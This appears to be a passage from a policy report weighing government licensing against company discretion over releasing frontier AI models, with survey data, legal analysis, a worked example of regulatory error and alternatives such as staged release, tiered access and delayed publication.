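Lobbying can push them the other way. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, which is now called regulatory capture. If a rule takes $1 from each of 100 million people and gives $100 million to one company, the company has a strong reason to lobby for it, while hardly anyone else will notice it. An AI company could lobby for lenient rules for itself or strict ones for its rivals. Farahany's newsletter notes that limits on open weights might suit companies such as OpenAI.

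The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes outside influence on the June executive order. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days to review a model. According to media reports cited by the Center, the investor David Sacks, who had left a White House post in March, helped persuade President Trump to delay the order. Sacks reportedly dropped his opposition after the review period was cut to 30 days. Some AI developers also made large donations to Trump or related projects while lobbying the administration. This doesn't prove that money influenced the change, since someone with no financial interest could also think 90 days was too long.

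The risk of regulatory capture is a weak argument for letting companies decide. Capture means that companies get what they want from officials, and a company that decides alone gets what it wants without lobbying. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* strongly criticises the June directive but still holds that private companies should not decide which risks society bears.

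| | Know most about | Main temptations | Answer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | Classified threats, and records they can demand | Refusing too much to avoid blame; favouring allies | Voters, legislators and courts |
| Companies | Training, tests and use of their own service | Releasing early to earn money or keep up with rivals | Customers, investors and courts |
| Users | Their own work and how well a model does it | Ignoring harm to strangers | Employers, customers and courts, if anyone can trace them |

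These differences suggest dividing the decisions. The blog post *Responsibility follows control* compares AI with road safety. The government sets standards for cars, manufacturers certify that they meet them, drivers must pass a test, and bars can lose their licences. Each rule applies to whoever controls the relevant decision. Under the same principle, a hospital would choose its own model, and medical regulators and negligence law would protect the patients, who did not choose it. A national authority would step in only over dangers that no hospital could judge, and under the post's proposal, it could rarely block a release.

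Such an authority also needs staff who can tell a dangerous model from a safe one. The Brennan Center reports that the Trump administration had cut the staff of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The agency was one of three that the June order made responsible for setting up the classified tests.

### Surveys of trust

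Americans have little confidence in either the government or AI companies. For *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults in February:

| Level of confidence | In the US government to regulate AI effectively | In US companies to develop and use AI responsibly |
|---|---|---|
| A great deal or quite a bit | 5% | 8% |
| Some | 20% | 25% |
| Not too much or none | 67% | 59% |
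| Not sure | 7% | 6% |

In August 2024, Pew had found the same 59 per cent sceptical of companies but only 62 per cent sceptical of the government. Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that Democrats have become more sceptical of the government than Republicans, reversing the earlier pattern. The change of president between the two surveys is a likely reason. If so, these answers partly measure what people think of the current administration, and a licensing agency would have to keep working under administrations that half the country distrusts.

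Most Americans still want the government to have the power to restrict AI. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* reports a poll of 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June, while the Commerce Department's directive was keeping Fable offline. Of those polled, 81 per cent said the government should be able to block an AI system found to pose a risk, including 83 per cent of Democrats and 80 per cent of Republicans. In August, Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* put support for strict regulation at 59 per cent and for minimal regulation at 25 per cent.

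Wording affects such results. *The AI Safety Majority*, by the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, found that support for oversight ranged from 59 to 78 per cent depending on how the question described it. Verasight's question also assumed that somebody had correctly identified a risk, which is the main difficulty.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked Americans who should determine how such AI develops. AI companies came fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. Together, the surveys suggest that Americans want someone to be able to stop a dangerous model but would prefer that person not to be a politician or a chief executive. The surveys do not show who would judge models well.

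### The American record in 2026

People can tolerate a decision-maker they distrust if they can check and correct its decisions. For that, the decision-maker must publish its criteria, so that developers know what to expect and favouritism is easier to spot. It must also explain its decisions, so that outsiders can look for mistakes, and let people appeal to somebody independent.

The United States government met none of these conditions in June. Transformer points out that the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic without a formal testing process or an agreed threshold for danger. The department did not publish its letter or its reasons. It acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts such decisions from the general law that lets courts review what agencies do. A company can still make constitutional claims or ask the department to reconsider.

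An unnamed official quoted by Axios, whose account Transformer reproduces, defended the administration by saying it had first asked Anthropic to pause the release and failed to persuade it. The official said the model had to stay restricted until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Commerce lifted the restrictions after 18 days. Another point in the administration's favour is that a full public explanation of the jailbreak could have helped attackers use it.

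Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, also thinks defenders need a better model before attackers get a similar one. The Center for American Progress accepts that the executive may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily, but wants Congress to require disclosure and judicial review, and possibly to give itself a way to overrule the restriction.

Urgency can justify acting before explaining, but it doesn't justify withholding the explanation once the danger has passed. Commerce could have described the type of risk without publishing the prompts. An independent reviewer could then have checked Anthropic's finding that other models were able to do the same exploit task. The government may have been right to worry, but the way it made its decision gave nobody else good reason to think so.

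OpenAI's limited preview and the unpublished August framework can be defended as voluntary, with no official refusal that needed explaining or could be appealed. That defence is weaker because Commerce had just forced a competitor's models offline. The Brennan Center also could not tell who would have the final say if the government and a developer still disagreed after 30 days.

Companies rarely meet these conditions either. A developer can withdraw a model or close an account without publishing its reasons, and the customer usually cannot appeal to an independent body. The customer can at least switch to another supplier, but a company that loses its national licence cannot get permission from another government to sell at home.

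### Free speech and due process

Courts could force an American licensing scheme to do better. How much better depends partly on whether publishing weights counts as speech under the First Amendment, which legal scholars dispute:

- **Weights as a tool.** Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that weights almost never express anything, because no human writes them or can read them. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, similarly sees them mainly as instructions for machines.
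- **Models as speech.** Another article in Lawfare replies that language models are models of expressive activity and have a clear claim to count as "pure speech".
- **Outputs as speech.** Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that the public has a right to receive ideas from any source, and that developers make protected editorial choices when they select training data and design safeguards.

The answer determines how strictly a court would examine a rule. Strict scrutiny requires the government to show that the rule serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Intermediate scrutiny requires only an important interest and a looser fit. A refusal to license a model because it gives working instructions for a nerve agent might survive either test, but a refusal because it criticises the president would almost certainly fail. Even the Lawfare article that denies weights are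 speech says a law against such criticism should be struck down. The article also gives an example of an unlawful safety rule, a policy of rejecting developers' certifications without reading them.

Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Mark and Scher (2025), who want the government to restrict dangerous models, are more optimistic in *Governing AI R&D*. They think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights. Even if it does, they expect a licensing scheme to survive as long as it has clear standards, prompt decisions, judicial review, and a requirement that the government justify any refusal.

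Mark and Scher also think a developer may have a right to a hearing before it loses a licence. They cite a 1971 case in which the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had to consider whether an uninsured driver might have been at fault in an accident before suspending the driver's licence. But the Court has also let officials seize diseased food without a hearing, so an order with 90 minutes' notice could be lawful in a real emergency if a fair hearing followed.

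Congress would have to create the licensing power, since Mark and Scher find that no agency clearly has it. They also warn that an agency may need more than 200 days to get approval each time it changes the information it demands from developers. Open-weight models now take about four to seven months to match closed ones, so the tests could be out of date before they began. Mark and Scher therefore want Congress to exempt the agency from some of these procedures. The exemption should cover updates to the tests but not a developer's right to be given reasons and to appeal.

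### An example of regulatory error

Even an honest, well-run regulator will make mistakes, and whether it does more good than harm depends on how harmful those mistakes are. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 5 per cent of new frontier models are dangerous to publish, and the regulator approves 20 per cent of the dangerous models and refuses 30 per cent of the safe ones. Each wrongful refusal deprives the public of 4 units of benefit, and each dangerous release does *L* units of harm.

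For each model it reviews, the regulator prevents an average harm of 0.05 × 0.8 × *L* = 0.04*L*. Its wrongful refusals cost an average of 0.95 × 0.3 × 4 = 1.14 units. Government control therefore beats open release if

0.04*L* > 1.14, or *L* > 28.5

Out of 1,000 models, this regulator would stop 40 dangerous ones, approve 10 dangerous ones and refuse 285 safe ones. Nearly nine in ten of its refusals would be mistakes. It would still be worth having if releasing a dangerous model did at least about seven times as much harm as refusing a safe one.

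The result depends heavily on how common dangerous models are. If only 1 per cent are dangerous, a dangerous release has to do more than 148.5 units of harm to justify control. The result also depends on foreign models. If half of the harm the regulator would have prevented happens anyway because people use similar models from abroad, the threshold doubles from 28.5 to 57. But if foreign models also restore half of the benefit lost when the regulator wrongly refuses safe models, the threshold returns to 28.5.

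The example also overstates the harm a regulator would prevent, because developers keep some dangerous models closed without being told to. And it uses a single value of *L* for harms as different as a costly fraud and a pandemic, though the risk of a pandemic could justify control even if one were very unlikely.

The most serious omission is abuse of the power to refuse. The example treats every wrongful refusal as an honest mistake, but an official could block a model because its developer had criticised the government or declined a military contract. The harm would go beyond the loss of one model, since other developers would learn to avoid offending officials. If abuse costs an average of *A* units for each model reviewed, the threshold becomes

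28.5 + 25*A*

With *A* = 1, a dangerous release must do more than 53.5 units of harm, almost twice the original figure. Nobody has a good estimate of *A*, but a regime's design can raise or lower it.

### Arrangements between the two regimes

Several arrangements try to keep some of the benefits of open release while allowing someone to stop or slow a dangerous model:

| Arrangement | Who decides | Correcting a wrongful restriction | Correcting a wrongful release |
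|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | The developer | It moves to the next stage | It can cut off access, until it publishes the weights |
| Tiered access | The developer, a regulator or an independent body | The decision-maker moves the model to a lower tier or admits more users | It can cut off users of a hosted model |
| Delayed publication | A legislature, or the developer | The delay ends | An emergency order can extend the delay before it ends |
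| Safe harbour | Independent evaluators, if the developer joins | The developer asks for a new evaluation or leaves the scheme | Evaluators can tighten the test for later models |
| Licensing with judicial review | An agency, subject to the courts | A court overturns the refusal | The agency can withdraw a hosted model |

None of them can recall published weights, so each depends on finding the most dangerous errors before publication.

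### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.AI used a staged release for GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It announced on 14 August that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safety controls, according to Axios. Tse and colleagues report that vetted security partners evaluated the model first, other users then got access through Z.AI's service, and Z.AI released the weights last. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI believed this was the first time a Chinese company had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying open weights, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

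The delay imposed little burden and gave no official any new power. But Z.AI had chosen its length before finishing the tests, and two weeks leaves little time for repairs. Z.AI's models had by then found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. If maintainers repaired these as fast as they had repaired the flaws Anthropic reported that spring, they would fix about 21 in two weeks. The model's safeguards also proved weak in Irregular's tests.

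Z.AI at first limited some of the model's hacking features to approved partners. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary limit with the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable hacking models. It also notes that Z.AI published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, while still withholding the main model's. Three days after the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Brockman has a competing product to sell, but even a neutral critic could only have objected, because Z.AI made the decision and only the Chinese government could have overruled it.

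Tse and colleagues have since proposed a more demanding procedure, in which a developer would sort models into a green zone for full release, a yellow zone for restricted or staged release, and a red zone for suspended release. This would improve on a fixed date if developers published in advance which test results lead to each zone and let outsiders run the tests. However, the decision would still be made by a company that wants to release its product.

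### Tiered access and delayed publication

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* describes three ways to assign models to its tiers. Developers could do it themselves, which is fast but leaves the assignments unverified. Regulators could set thresholds in law, which carries authority but is slow and crude. The third option, which the paper favors, is for an independent evaluation body, such as a national AI safety institute, to assign tiers using published criteria.

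The body would assess a model's capability, its autonomy, the field in which people use it, and its purpose and safety record. The most restrictive of these four results would determine the tier. This rule is cautious, but one mistaken assessment can be enough to put a model in too high a tier. If each assessment makes that mistake 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the rule will place about 34 per cent of models too high.

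A model could also go up a tier until its developer supplies evidence that it is safe. Mark and Scher would put the burden of proof on the government instead. The developer knows more about its model, so requiring the developer to run tests and hand over the results is reasonable. But nobody can prove that a general-purpose model is harmless, so the body should have to show a specific danger before it keeps the model in the higher tier permanently.

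Delayed publication is simpler. For example, a law could let developers sell a new frontier model as a hosted service immediately but make them wait six months before publishing its weights. Suppose the wait causes a loss of 1 unit for each safe model and prevents half the harm from each dangerous one. Using the earlier numbers, delay beats immediate release if a dangerous release does more than 0.95 ÷ 0.025 = 38 units of harm. This threshold is worse than the honest regulator's 28.5, because every safe model has to wait, but better than the 53.5 for a regulator that sometimes abuses its power.

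A fixed delay that applies to everyone gives officials no way to punish a particular company. But because a few months help much less against biological weapons than against hacking, the law would need a way to extend the delay for a specific, proven danger. That exception would give officials back some discretion, so they would need to give reasons for an extension and allow an appeal.

### A safe harbour for open releases

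Leading American developers want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. The Manhattan Institute's October proposal would require companies that accept this protection to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation.

A hospital or university could plan around the schedule instead of depending on a company's goodwill. The government would also have less power than under licensing, because a company could decline the terms and carry on as before.

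The bargain works only if the protection is valuable enough to attract the companies with the best models. It could harm competition, since companies that meet to discuss security can easily discuss prices or new rivals. The law would have to limit what they could discuss and end the protection of any company that missed its release dates, unless a failed evaluation explained the delay. The evaluators would need to be independent of both the companies and the White House, or the evaluations could become another way to delay inconvenient releases.

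The proposal does little for a small open developer that doesn't need antitrust protection. A safe harbour against lawsuits would help such a developer more, and could apply if it had passed the same evaluation and disclosed its results honestly. A victim would then have to seek compensation from the person who misused the model, who may have no money. A public fund could compensate victims in such cases, though taxpayers or the industry would have to pay for it.

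### Licensing that courts can review

Licensing is the only one of these arrangements that can permanently stop a domestic developer that wants to publish a dangerous model. It also creates the greatest opportunity for abuse, so it needs the strongest checks. The agency should publish which model abilities lead it to refuse a license, but keep its current test questions secret. It should decide by a fixed deadline and give written reasons. A judge could examine classified evidence in private, as American courts already do in some national security cases.

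Appeals can greatly improve a regulator's results. Suppose the courts reverse half of the wrongful refusals in the earlier example, but also release one in ten of the dangerous models that the regulator had stopped. The threshold then falls from 28.5 units to about 16, before counting any reduction in abuse. The benefit depends on how quickly the courts rule, since a developer that wins after two years has an obsolete model.

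Mark and Scher suggest that licences should expire unless the developer renews them, so that no company gains a permanent entitlement. This makes sense for hosted models, which the agency can retest as new dangers appear, but it has little effect on published weights, because copies will outlast any licence. A court reviewing a refused licence should therefore keep the weights private until it rules, and should have to rule within weeks. A safe model loses much of its value if the court takes too long, but if the court allows publication and then rules for the government, it cannot enforce its decision.
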